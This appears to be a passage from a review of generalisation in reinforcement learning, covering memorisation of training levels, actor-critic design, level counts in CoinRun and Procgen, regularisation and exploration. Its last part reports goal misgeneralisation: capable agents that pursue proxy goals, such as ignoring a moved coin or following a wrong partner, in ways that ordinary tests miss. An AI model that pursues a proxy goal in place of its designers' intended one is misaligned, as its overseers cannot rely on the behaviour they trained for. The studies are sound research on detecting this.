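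A second training level with c = −1 would fix this, because it adds the equation u − v = 1, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are u = 1 and v = 0. But real scenery has far more than one extra reading. In their default experiment, Song and colleagues used 100 useful readings and 1,000 level-dependent ones, so many policies can be perfect in training and wrong on other levels. In their tests, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-dependent readings.

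Song and colleagues tested how much a network can memorise from scenery alone by hiding the useful half of each observation in a simple control problem. A plain image-processing network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A deeper design called IMPALA could memorise two levels but not five, and an enlarged IMPALA could not memorise even two, although it had the most parameters of the three. These limits are specific to that problem, but they show that a network with more parameters isn't always better at memorising, since its structure also affects what it learns easily.

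### Predicting the reward still to come

Many agents have two parts. The policy, or actor, picks actions, and the *value function*, or critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more likely when the outcome is better than the critic predicted, and less likely when it is worse. The difference between outcome and prediction estimates the action's *advantage*. In agents that learn from images, the actor and critic have usually shared most of one neural network, so both use the same internal features.

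Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sharing a network between the actor and the critic encourages memorisation, because the critic needs information that the actor doesn't. They compare two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game that gives 10 points for reaching a goal, which is always to the right. Both levels open with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, and the correct action in both is to move right. But a trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so the critic has to tell the levels apart to estimate their values accurately.

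Because the critic discounts later rewards, the two openings have different values:

V₁ = 10·γ²⁴ and V₂ = 10·γ⁵⁰

With γ = 0.99, for example, these are about 7.9 and 6.1. A critic that can't distinguish the levels does best by predicting the average, 7.0, and is off by about 0.9 each time. The two screens don't differ in any way relevant to play, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A critic that links black with 7.9 and blue with 6.1 makes no error. Training the critic therefore favours features that identify the level. If the actor shares those features, it can easily come to depend on them too.

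Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this in an agent trained on 200 Ninja levels. Its predicted value rose almost in a straight line over an episode, as it would if the agent could predict how many steps remained. The predicted value of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way. They also trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of two other games, and the agents that did better on new levels had *less* accurate critics. This correlation is limited evidence, because training on more levels makes lengths harder to memorise but can also improve play on new levels for other reasons.

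Raileanu and Fergus's remedy gives more direct evidence. They trained the critic as a separate network and had the policy network predict advantages instead of values. An advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so it should depend less on the length of the level. Across the 16 Procgen games, this agent scored 162% as much on new levels as PPO, a standard algorithm with a shared network. A rival method called PPG did better on the training levels (145% of PPO's score against 131%) but worse on new ones (152%). In a smaller comparison on four games, an agent with separate networks did worse on new levels when its policy network predicted values instead of advantages. This fits the explanation, though Raileanu and Fergus say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why advantages help.

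Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the level information directly. They used mutual information:

I(Z; L) = H(L) − H(L | Z)

Here L is the identity of the level, Z is the network's internal features, and H measures uncertainty. If 200 levels are equally likely, H(L) is about 7.6 bits. The mutual information then ranges from zero, when the features are independent of the level, to 7.6 bits, when they always identify it. When Garcin and colleagues split PPO's shared network in two, the actor's features carried 20% less information about the level than the shared features had, and the critic's carried 35% more. Raileanu and Fergus described this asymmetry.

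Garcin and colleagues also qualify the earlier account by noting that even an ideal actor may reveal something about the level. For example, an agent might inspect parts on an assembly line, where some levels contain more faulty parts than others. Its features only need to distinguish "accept" from "reject", but a long run of "reject" suggests that the level is one with more faulty parts. Value information doesn't always harm the actor either. PPG trains the actor's features to predict values, and it generalises well. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to its large and varied batches of experience, which favour information that holds across levels.

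*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests a critic that is given the level's identity. A critic without this information can misjudge actions. Suppose two levels contain the same situation with the same two actions. The first action is better in both levels, with rewards of 1 against 0.9 in the easy level and 0.2 against 0 in the hard one. As the policy improves, a critic that can't tell the levels apart settles on a prediction of about 0.6. Compared with this prediction, the worse action in the easy level looks good (0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3), and the better action in the hard level looks bad (0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4).

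The critic received the number of each training level, but the actor never did. In the better of the two designs, the combined score rose by 40.8% on new Procgen levels and by 24.2% on the training levels, so the gain seems to come at least partly from better learning in general. Some scores were very low, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. In Heist, every version averaged below 0.3 on new levels, whereas Keshari measured 3.15 for random play, possibly under different settings.

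In a simulated walking task, Liu and colleagues also gave the actor information identifying its terrain. Returns collapsed on both the training terrains and new ones. Memorisation does not readily explain this result, because an agent that had merely memorised its training terrains should still have done well on them. The safer conclusion from all three studies is that a critic can benefit from recognising the level, but an actor that depends on the same features risks doing poorly on new levels.

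### Mazes with random rewards

An agent could score well on its training levels and poorly on others for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues devised a test in which an agent can score well in training only by memorising.

The mazes contain five objects. Two diamonds are worth 1 point each, two hazards subtract 1 point each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode, so the maximum score is 2.1. The time-out penalty applies after 200 steps, and the agent loses 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall or obstacle. The easiest version is an empty 9×9 room. The other two are 13×13 rooms, one with eight scattered blocks and one with walls that form tunnels.

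Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes. They then repeated the experiment, randomly flipping the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes but keeping the normal rewards in the test mazes. A diamond might be worth +1 in one training maze and −1 in the next, but the signs within each maze never changed. With a flip probability of one half, an object's appearance doesn't predict whether it is good or bad, so the agent can only learn the signs maze by maze.

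The table shows how convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, performed in the empty room. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues ran 20 training jobs and averaged the results of the three with the highest training reward.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random signs: training | Random signs: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
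| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training score is perfect in every row, while the score on new mazes ranges from −0.1 to 2.1, so we can't tell the agents apart by their training scores. With random reward signs, the agents still scored 2.0 on a thousand training mazes, which is almost the maximum. They could only have done that by memorising which objects were good in each maze.

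Memorising the mazes requires little storage. Five random signs, with the all-negative case excluded, allow 31 combinations, or almost five bits per maze, so the signs for a thousand mazes would fit in about 620 bytes. The network must also recognise each maze, which is harder. At 10,000 mazes the agents began to fall short, with a training score of 1.2, while a larger convolutional network reached 1.6. Extra capacity therefore helped with memorising in these mazes, unlike in the scenery-only test of Song and colleagues.

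With a flip probability of 20%, most diamonds are still good, so there is a real rule with many exceptions. The results show agents shifting from memorising mazes to learning this rule as the number of training mazes grows. Agents trained on 10 mazes scored 2.1 in training and −0.3 on new mazes, while agents trained on 10,000 scored 1.6 and 1.5. Presumably the larger set had too many exceptions for the network to store, and following the rule was the best it could do.

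### Why noise does not replace new levels

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sticky actions and random starts could prevent or reveal this kind of memorisation. For random starts, they placed the agent at a random position in the maze and did not change the walls or objects.

Adding the noise during training helped a little. In the empty room, random starts somewhat improved the scores on new mazes, but the agents could still memorise random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave similar results. In the room with blocks, combining random starts with sticky actions made large sets of random mazes harder to memorise. In the tunnels, the combination made little difference to the training scores, and serious overfitting remained.

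Zhang and colleagues then trained agents without noise and tested them with noise on the same mazes. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored high on this test, which they should have failed if noise could reveal memorisation.

The recorded routes of one agent, trained on only 10 tunnel mazes, suggest why. In an unfamiliar maze, it wandered around its starting corner and bumped into walls until time ran out. In a training maze with sticky actions, it was sometimes pushed a square off its route, but it stepped back and collected everything. Zhang and colleagues call what it had learned a "soft" lookup table, meaning that the stored solution also covers situations close to the original ones. The agent had probably already seen many of these off-route squares in training, because it drew its actions at random from the policy's probabilities.

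A random start disrupted this agent much more. When placed in an unfamiliar part of the same training maze, it stayed trapped in a corner for all 200 steps and scored −1.34 points. Random starts can therefore reveal that an agent has memorised routes, but they did not reveal memorisation in another agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. That agent had learned to find its way around from any position and had memorised only which objects to collect.

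Turning up the noise doesn't separate the agents that memorised from those that learned. Zhang and colleagues raised the stickiness as high as 0.99, so that the game almost always used the action the agent had chosen one step earlier. Scores fell only slightly, because that action usually still leads towards the goal. In a second version, the game repeats the action it last *executed*, so an old action can persist for many steps. This seems closer to what Machado and colleagues describe, since they say a new action can take several steps to take effect. At a stickiness of 0.99, agents in this version stood still almost all the time, and every agent failed, whether it had trained on 10 mazes or 10,000.

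Adding randomness within the training levels doesn't change which n levels a test averages over. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for games with randomness, classifies sticky actions as noise that affects only what the agent's actions can influence. In a maze, this noise can change the agent's position and which objects it has collected, but not the walls or the value of each object, so everything the agent has memorised about them still applies.

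This is consistent with the Atari results, because Machado and colleagues were testing for a different weakness. A single fixed game may have no new levels to test on, and sticky actions at least prevent an agent from scoring well by replaying a fixed list of button presses. Where new levels exist, Zhang and colleagues recommend using them even if the game is already noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports the two kinds of test separately. It switches sticky actions off when it tests agents on Atari games with altered graphics or behaviour, so that the effect of the noise can't be confused with the effect of the alteration. It then gives the scores with sticky actions to show how well the policies cope with noise.

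## How many training levels an agent needs, and what else narrows the gap

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an agent's perfect training score was a poor guide to its performance on new mazes after training on 10 mazes, and a fairly good one after training on 10,000. Several experiments have measured how many levels are enough, and the number depends on the game and the network.

### Counting levels in CoinRun

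In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it at once, and the level times out after 1,000 steps. Levels come in three difficulties, which affect their length and the number of obstacles.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with newly drawn training sets, and did this for two networks: a small one with three convolutional layers and the deeper IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

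| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new levels | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

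The small network overfits heavily with fewer than 4,000 levels and still has a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000. IMPALA's gap at 16,000 is 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. So even for one game, the number of levels needed depends on the network.

Replaying levels doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. If the agents with fixed sets played roughly two million episodes, about as many as the agent with unlimited levels, they played each level about 20,000 times in the set of 100 and still about 125 times in the set of 16,000.

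The table also shows why a small gap is the wrong target. When the small network trains on 16,000 levels instead of 100, its gap shrinks by 31 points, but 10 of those points come from a lower training score. An agent with a smaller gap can also be worse at new levels. IMPALA trained on 2,000 levels has a gap of 6.9 points, four times that of the small network trained on 16,000, but it solves more new levels (90.9% against 87.6%).

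The agent needed many more training levels in RandomMazes, where it sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it. It has to remember where it has been, so Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues added a memory component to IMPALA. The gap was 24 points with 1,000 mazes, 11.7 with 16,000 and about 5.5 with 32,000, and it fell below one point only with 64,000. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the memory component generalises poorly, but they did not test this.

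### Why training scores can rise with more levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment on the sixteen Procgen games, training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

One such training run takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so few researchers can do enough runs to plot whole curves. The paper therefore recommends fixed sizes for routine comparisons: 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 levels and 25 million steps at the easy setting, which needs about an eighth of the computation. The hard setting uses 500 because generalisation starts to appear at around that size. Training on 500 levels is useful for telling methods apart, but it doesn't follow that an agent needs only 500.

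In many Procgen games, the training score rose once the number of training levels passed a certain point. This is surprising because in supervised learning, a model usually fits its training data less well as the data grow, since there is more to fit. The small network followed that pattern on CoinRun, where its training score fell with more levels.

The clearest numbers come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game from the CoinRun paper. The agent gets one point for each of several coins and nine more for collecting them all.

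| Training levels | Training score | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

A plausible explanation is that the agent can memorise 100 levels, while 1,600 are too many to memorise easily and too few to teach the game well. With more levels than that, the training score rises because the agent gets better at the game in general.

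Both papers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A random generator makes some levels much easier than others, and what the agent learns on the easy ones helps it with the hard ones. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme by training an agent on only one hard level in each of eight Procgen games. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight, because random play almost never reaches a reward on those levels, so the agent had nothing to learn from.

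The rise may partly reflect learning speed. Agents on CoinRun-Platforms were still learning when they reached their limit of 2 billion steps. With unlimited levels, the score levelled off only after about 6 billion steps, at around 20 points. Larger training sets helped agents learn faster, but we can't tell from these scores how well each agent would have done with enough training.

### Overfitting to the generator

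Training on more levels from one generator can only remove the part of the drop that comes from having a finite sample. An agent can still depend on patterns specific to that generator. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) checked for this dependence in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* by training agents on generated levels and testing them on human-designed ones.

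The researchers used versions of four classic games, each with five human-made levels, and wrote a level generator for each game with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Depending on the difficulty, a generator could produce between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels, and the agent got a new one in every episode.

For comparison, agents trained on a single human-made level of Zelda scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but did worse than random play on three of the other four human-made levels.

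Training on generated levels eliminated this kind of overfitting. The best Zelda agents earned 66% of the maximum on new generated levels at full difficulty, but only between 11% and 47% on the human-made levels. The gap was wider in Frogs, a version of Frogger, where agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-made ones.

One of the human-made Frogs levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four resemble some of the generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues say it isn't clear why the agents fail there too. In Solarfox, an agent earned 63% of the maximum on hard generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-made ones. That shows little sign of overfitting to the generator, though it comes from a single training run. How much an agent overfits to a generator seems to depend a lot on what the generator leaves out.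 For example, CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent can't learn what to do when the coin is somewhere else, however many of its levels it trains on.

The Frogs result also supports the curriculum explanation. Agents that trained at full difficulty from the start never won a hard level. The ones that reached 57% began with the easiest levels, and the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The same scheme lowered scores in Boulderdash, where the agents never got past a difficulty of 0.2 and scored 4.9 on hard levels, against 8.3 for agents trained on hard levels throughout.

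### Larger networks and networks that discard position

When more levels aren't available, a different network can help. With 500 CoinRun levels, switching from the small network to IMPALA added almost ten percentage points to the share of new levels solved, but only one point to the training score. An even larger version of IMPALA did better still, though the added gain was smaller. On Procgen, doubling and quadrupling the channels in each of IMPALA's layers also improved scores on new levels, while the small network almost completely failed to learn.

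This is somewhat surprising, because a larger network can usually memorise more. Neither paper tests an explanation. Later work suggests that the number of parameters matters less than where in the network they are.

Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) report in *Impoola* that a programming mistake shrank one layer of their IMPALA network to a tiny fraction of its size, yet the agent still played well. In the version they mostly used, that layer normally holds 73% of all the parameters. It is so large because it takes in the full output of the convolutional part of the network, which consists of 64 feature maps. Each map is an 8×8 grid that records how strongly some visual feature appears in each part of the screen. Connecting all 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers to the layer's 256 units takes about a million weights.

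Impoola first averages each map into a single number, so the layer receives 64 numbers and needs fewer than 17,000 parameters. The average preserves what is on the screen but loses most of the information about where it is. To check this, Trumpp and colleagues shifted all the fish in images from the game Bigfish together by up to eight pixels. This changed IMPALA's action probabilities substantially and Impoola's much less.

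The largest Impoola network had 35% fewer parameters than IMPALA and scored 17% higher on new Procgen levels. At the easy setting, the two scored similarly on the training levels, so most of the improvement there was in generalisation. Impoola discards objects' exact positions, which can identify a particular level. This may be why it generalises better, though the paper doesn't test this directly. IMPALA still did better in CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training. In those games the view always centres on the agent, so an object's position on the screen shows where it is relative to the agent.

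### Penalties, masks and noise

Supervised learning has standard remedies for overfitting, called regularisation. An *L2 penalty* adds w · (sum of the squared weights) to the error that training minimises, so the network uses large weights only where they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them.

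Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tried both methods with 500 CoinRun training levels. The best settings were w = 0.0001 and a 10% chance of switching off each unit. Both methods noticeably narrowed the gap, but dropout helped less and made training slower. They also tried *data augmentation*, which alters the training images, by covering random parts of them with coloured rectangles. This improved scores on new levels. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the statistics of each batch of data. Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that the three methods address much the same weakness.

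The linear example from Song and colleagues shows how one of these methods, an L2 penalty, can fail. The policy puts weight u on the useful reading and weight v on the level-dependent one, and any pair with u + v = 1 is perfect on the single training level. Of these pairs, the penalty favours the one with the smallest u² + v², which is u = v = 1/2, the same policy that failed on the new level.

Suppose augmentation replaces the level-dependent reading with random noise that averages zero. The expected squared error is then

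(u − 1)² · E[x²] + v² · E[noise²]

which is smallest at u = 1 and v = 0, the policy that works on every level. But if the augmentation hits both readings equally often, neither has an advantage and the weights are equal again. Augmentation works best when it changes things that don't matter and leaves alone the things that do, so a good choice for one game may be a poor one for another.

Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these regularisers on CoinRun. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave it a bonus for varying its choices, and the two methods worked about equally well. The researchers expect the effect to differ substantially between games and to be smaller in games that are already very random. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, noise during training had helped only a little.

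### Exploring more than the training levels require

Random actions also take an agent to places it wouldn't otherwise visit. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) argues that visiting these places helps the agent on new levels even when it doesn't help on the training levels.

The simplest demonstration uses a 5×5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is in an adjacent corner, four moves away. The agent earns 2 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for every other move, so the best return is 1.88. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away, so the best return is 1.72. A policy that has learned only the direct route may not reach the goal from there. If the agent keeps walking into a wall until the episode ends after 250 steps, it scores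 −10.

The experiment compares two versions of Q-learning. One mostly takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one. The other picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln t / N(s, a))

where N(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried action a in square s, t is the total number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Actions that the agent has rarely tried get a large bonus, so it keeps visiting neglected parts of the grid. Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the version with the bonus reliably found the best route too, while the other did worse and varied widely between runs.

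The agent stores its values in a table, so its failure comes only from missing experience, not from a neural network memorising scenery. However, the new start is a deliberate change rather than a fresh draw from the training source. Jiang and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its results from the new start, so those results are not truly held out, though this applies to both methods.

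On a new Procgen level, an agent often makes a mistake and ends up in a situation that a well-trained agent would rarely meet on the training levels. An agent that explored such situations in training may know how to recover. Jiang and colleagues' method for these games, EDE, trains several sets of value estimates and favours actions whose estimates differ between sets, because the difference suggests that more experience would help.

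The method ignores uncertainty that the agent can't reduce by exploring. In the two Ninja levels with the same opening, for example, the agent can't tell how long the level will be, and visiting the opening again doesn't help. Methods that sought out both this kind of uncertainty and the kind that exploration can reduce did worse on Procgen than plain DQN.

On new Procgen levels, EDE's interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) was more than twice that of QR-DQN, the strongest earlier method of the same family. On a survival game called Crafter, EDE scored 11.7%, while Rainbow, the algorithm it was built on, scored 4.3%. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so there is no fixed training set to overfit, and the gain there must come from faster learning. Some of the Procgen gain may also come from faster learning.

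### Procgen scores in 2026

Many Procgen studies use the easy protocol of 200 training levels and 25 million steps. They usually rescale each game's score so that 0 is the score of an agent trained with the screen hidden, which isn't quite the same as random play, and 1 is roughly the best achievable score.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on this scale, agents now score about 0.9 on their 200 training levels. On new levels, the best IMPALA agent reached an interquartile mean of 0.527 and the best Impoola agent 0.674. Seven years after Procgen appeared, a good agent still scores about a quarter lower on new levels than on its training levels.

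Part of Impoola's result comes from sharper images. Procgen normally shows the agent 64×64-pixel images, in which small objects are hard to make out. As the resolution rose from 48×48 to 112×112, the widest Impoola network's training score changed little, but its gap fell from about 0.3 to 0.23. The largest gains were in games such as Dodgeball and Starpilot, where the agent has to track small moving objects. By contrast, IMPALA, whose largest layer grows with the square of the resolution, scored worse on new levels as the resolution rose above 80×80.

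Trumpp and colleagues also shrank the output of IMPALA's largest layer from 256 numbers to 50. The training score fell and the score on new levels rose. Judged by training scores alone, the change would have been rejected. The gap between the two scores narrowed, but it would also have narrowed if the agent had only become worse at its training levels.

Liu and colleagues, who gave the critic the level's identity, trained on 200 levels, 100 easy and 100 hard. Their table of final returns for the sixteen games covers those training levels, not new ones, so their scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

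With an unlimited supply of levels, the difficulty shifts from generalising to continuing to learn. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Kinetix, a physics game with generated tasks. With the usual 2,048 parallel copies of the game, agents stopped improving after less than 10 billion steps and then got worse. The researchers think each update changed the policy too much for the little data it was based on, so the policy jumped around a good solution without settling. More parallel copies supply more data per update and make the policy change more slowly relative to the experience it collects. With just over a million copies on 128 graphics processors, agents kept improving up to a trillion steps.

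Beukman and colleagues tested their agents on a fixed sample of tasks from the same generator that supplied the training tasks, so the higher scores reflect better play across what that generator produces. The scores don't show that a million parallel copies would help an agent with only 200 levels to learn from, and the researchers did not test this on Procgen.

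## When the training levels cannot tell right behaviour from wrong

More training levels help only if they contain what the agent needs to learn. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so a policy that heads for the coin earns the same reward on every level as one that just runs right. The agent cannot learn which policy its designers wanted from such levels, however many there are.

### Distinguishing levels

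A level is *distinguishing* if the intended behaviour and some rival behaviour earn different rewards on it. Suppose π is a policy that does what the designer intended and ρ is a rival. If R(π, ℓ) = R(ρ, ℓ) on every training level, then

In(π) = In(ρ)

and picking the policy with the highest training score leaves the choice between π and ρ open. Optimising harder doesn't help, and neither does a larger sample, as long as it contains no distinguishing levels.

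In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) contrast the true goal, which is the reward function the designer has in mind, with a proxy goal, which is another reward function that usually leads to the same behaviour. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In one of their games, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top-left corner, a mouse with the proxy goal of reaching that corner also finds the cheese. Moving the cheese usually makes the level distinguishing, though not if the mouse has to pass the cheese on its way to the corner.

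When no training level separates right behaviour from wrong, which one the agent learns depends on the learner's built-in preferences, or *inductive biases*. The network's structure and the training algorithm make some policies easier to learn than others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a formal version of this problem. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but call for very different behaviour elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

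### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using PPO and a network based on IMPALA. In these levels, the coin was worth 10 points and was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put it at a random reachable place.

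The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin unless they happened to run into it. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the policy remains capable on new levels but behaves as if it had a different goal. "Goal" here describes only the behaviour, and the network need not represent a goal internally. The experiment has become a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the term.

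Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a simple script that always moves right, sometimes jumping. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it may only mean that the trained agent survives longer and so runs into more coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

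Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a cleaner control by making the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, so it was probably collecting coins by accident. In a similar control by Langosco and colleagues, agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it would, so the coin may have had a little influence on them.

The agents might also have learned to head for the end wall rather than to run right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The critic's predicted value, however, was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the actor and the critic had learned different goals, neither of them the intended one, even though they were trained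 together on the same rewards.

A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a broken one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and can follow a partner that knows the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, it followed that partner competently and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past rewards. It scored far below a random policy.

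### What the learner falls back on

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Their Keys and Chests game is an example of a proxy with more frequent feedback. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

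It is hard to predict whether an agent will follow an object's colour or its shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found instead that shape usually had more influence than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some on one target and others on two in succession, then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The two studies used different mazes and objects, and it would be unwise to draw a general rule from either.

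The choices of Brown and Young's agents were largely consistent, though. If each object gets a single score for how strongly an agent prefers it, the scores correctly predict which object the agent chooses more often in about 90% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate them. Training had not rewarded this consistency. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, and swapping the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents with the same final training task can therefore behave differently in situations where that task doesn't determine what they should do.

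### How rare is too rare

Agents can learn the right behaviour even if only a few training levels distinguish it from the wrong one. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

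But 2% of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 levels, whereas 2% of the 200 levels in the easy Procgen protocol is four. A small training set may contain no distinguishing levels at all. If a share α of the generator's levels is distinguishing, the chance that n independent draws include none is

(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 1%, the chance that a training set contains no level that distinguishes right behaviour from wrong is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, for 200 levels and 0.7% for 500. With α = 0.1%, the chance is 82% for 200 levels and 61% for 500. A single such level isn't much reassurance either, because the agent could memorise it as an exception. With α = 1%, a set of 200 levels has a 40% chance of containing at most one.

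Even if such levels keep turning up, the training signal is weak. The rival behaviour reduces the average return by only

α · d

where d is the average reward it loses on a distinguishing level. In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 59% of the time, so it loses about 4 of the 10 points when the coin moves. If that happens in 1% of levels, the cost is 0.04 points per episode. The best agents in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments failed on about 2% of levels even with unlimited training levels, which costs 0.2 points per episode. Ignoring the coin would therefore cost much less than the mistakes these agents were already making.

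Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so it falls short by at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may end with that policy, which can do very badly on new levels if most of them are distinguishing. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on which near-optimal policies the learner tends to find.

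Their experiments show that it does happen. They trained agents on a fresh batch of generated levels at every update, so the failures did not come from having too few levels. In the maze with the cheese usually in the corner, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in Keys and Chests. It was about 1% in a third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy is to reach the dish.

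The kind of variation in the training levels also matters. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region near one corner where the cheese could appear. Agents did better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

### Why an ordinary held-out test can miss the problem

Testing on fresh seeds from the same generator doesn't reveal this failure. If the coin is always on the right in both the training and held-out levels, an agent that ignores it can score almost perfectly on both, so the generalisation gap is close to zero. The whole drop on moved-coin levels comes from the deliberate change, which an ordinary held-out test doesn't measure. If the generator moved the coin in 1% of levels, the training and held-out scores would both fall by 0.04 points, leaving the gap the same. The fall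 would also be hard to notice, because the standard error of the average score over 500 levels is about 0.06 points for an agent that solves 98% of levels.

The tester therefore has to vary the suspected cue on purpose and hold everything else fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 mazes that had the same walls and mouse starting position but different cheese positions. The results show where in the maze a policy can find the cheese, which an average would not. For example, a policy might do well when the cheese is near the corner and badly when it is anywhere else.

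Random play is too weak a baseline for the moved-coin test, because an agent can score far better by running right and ignoring the coin. The invisible-coin control seems a better baseline than Armstrong and colleagues' script, since it keeps the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles and removes only its ability to see the coin.

These tests depend on someone suspecting the cue. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout training and that it is hard to anticipate which will matter later. Brown and Young could test every pair of objects because their mazes contained little else. In a richer game, a tester can check only some of the cues the agent might be following, and an agent that passes those checks may still be following one of the others.

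### States the agent never reaches

Information can also be missing because the agent never reaches the situations that would provide it, even if the training levels contain them.

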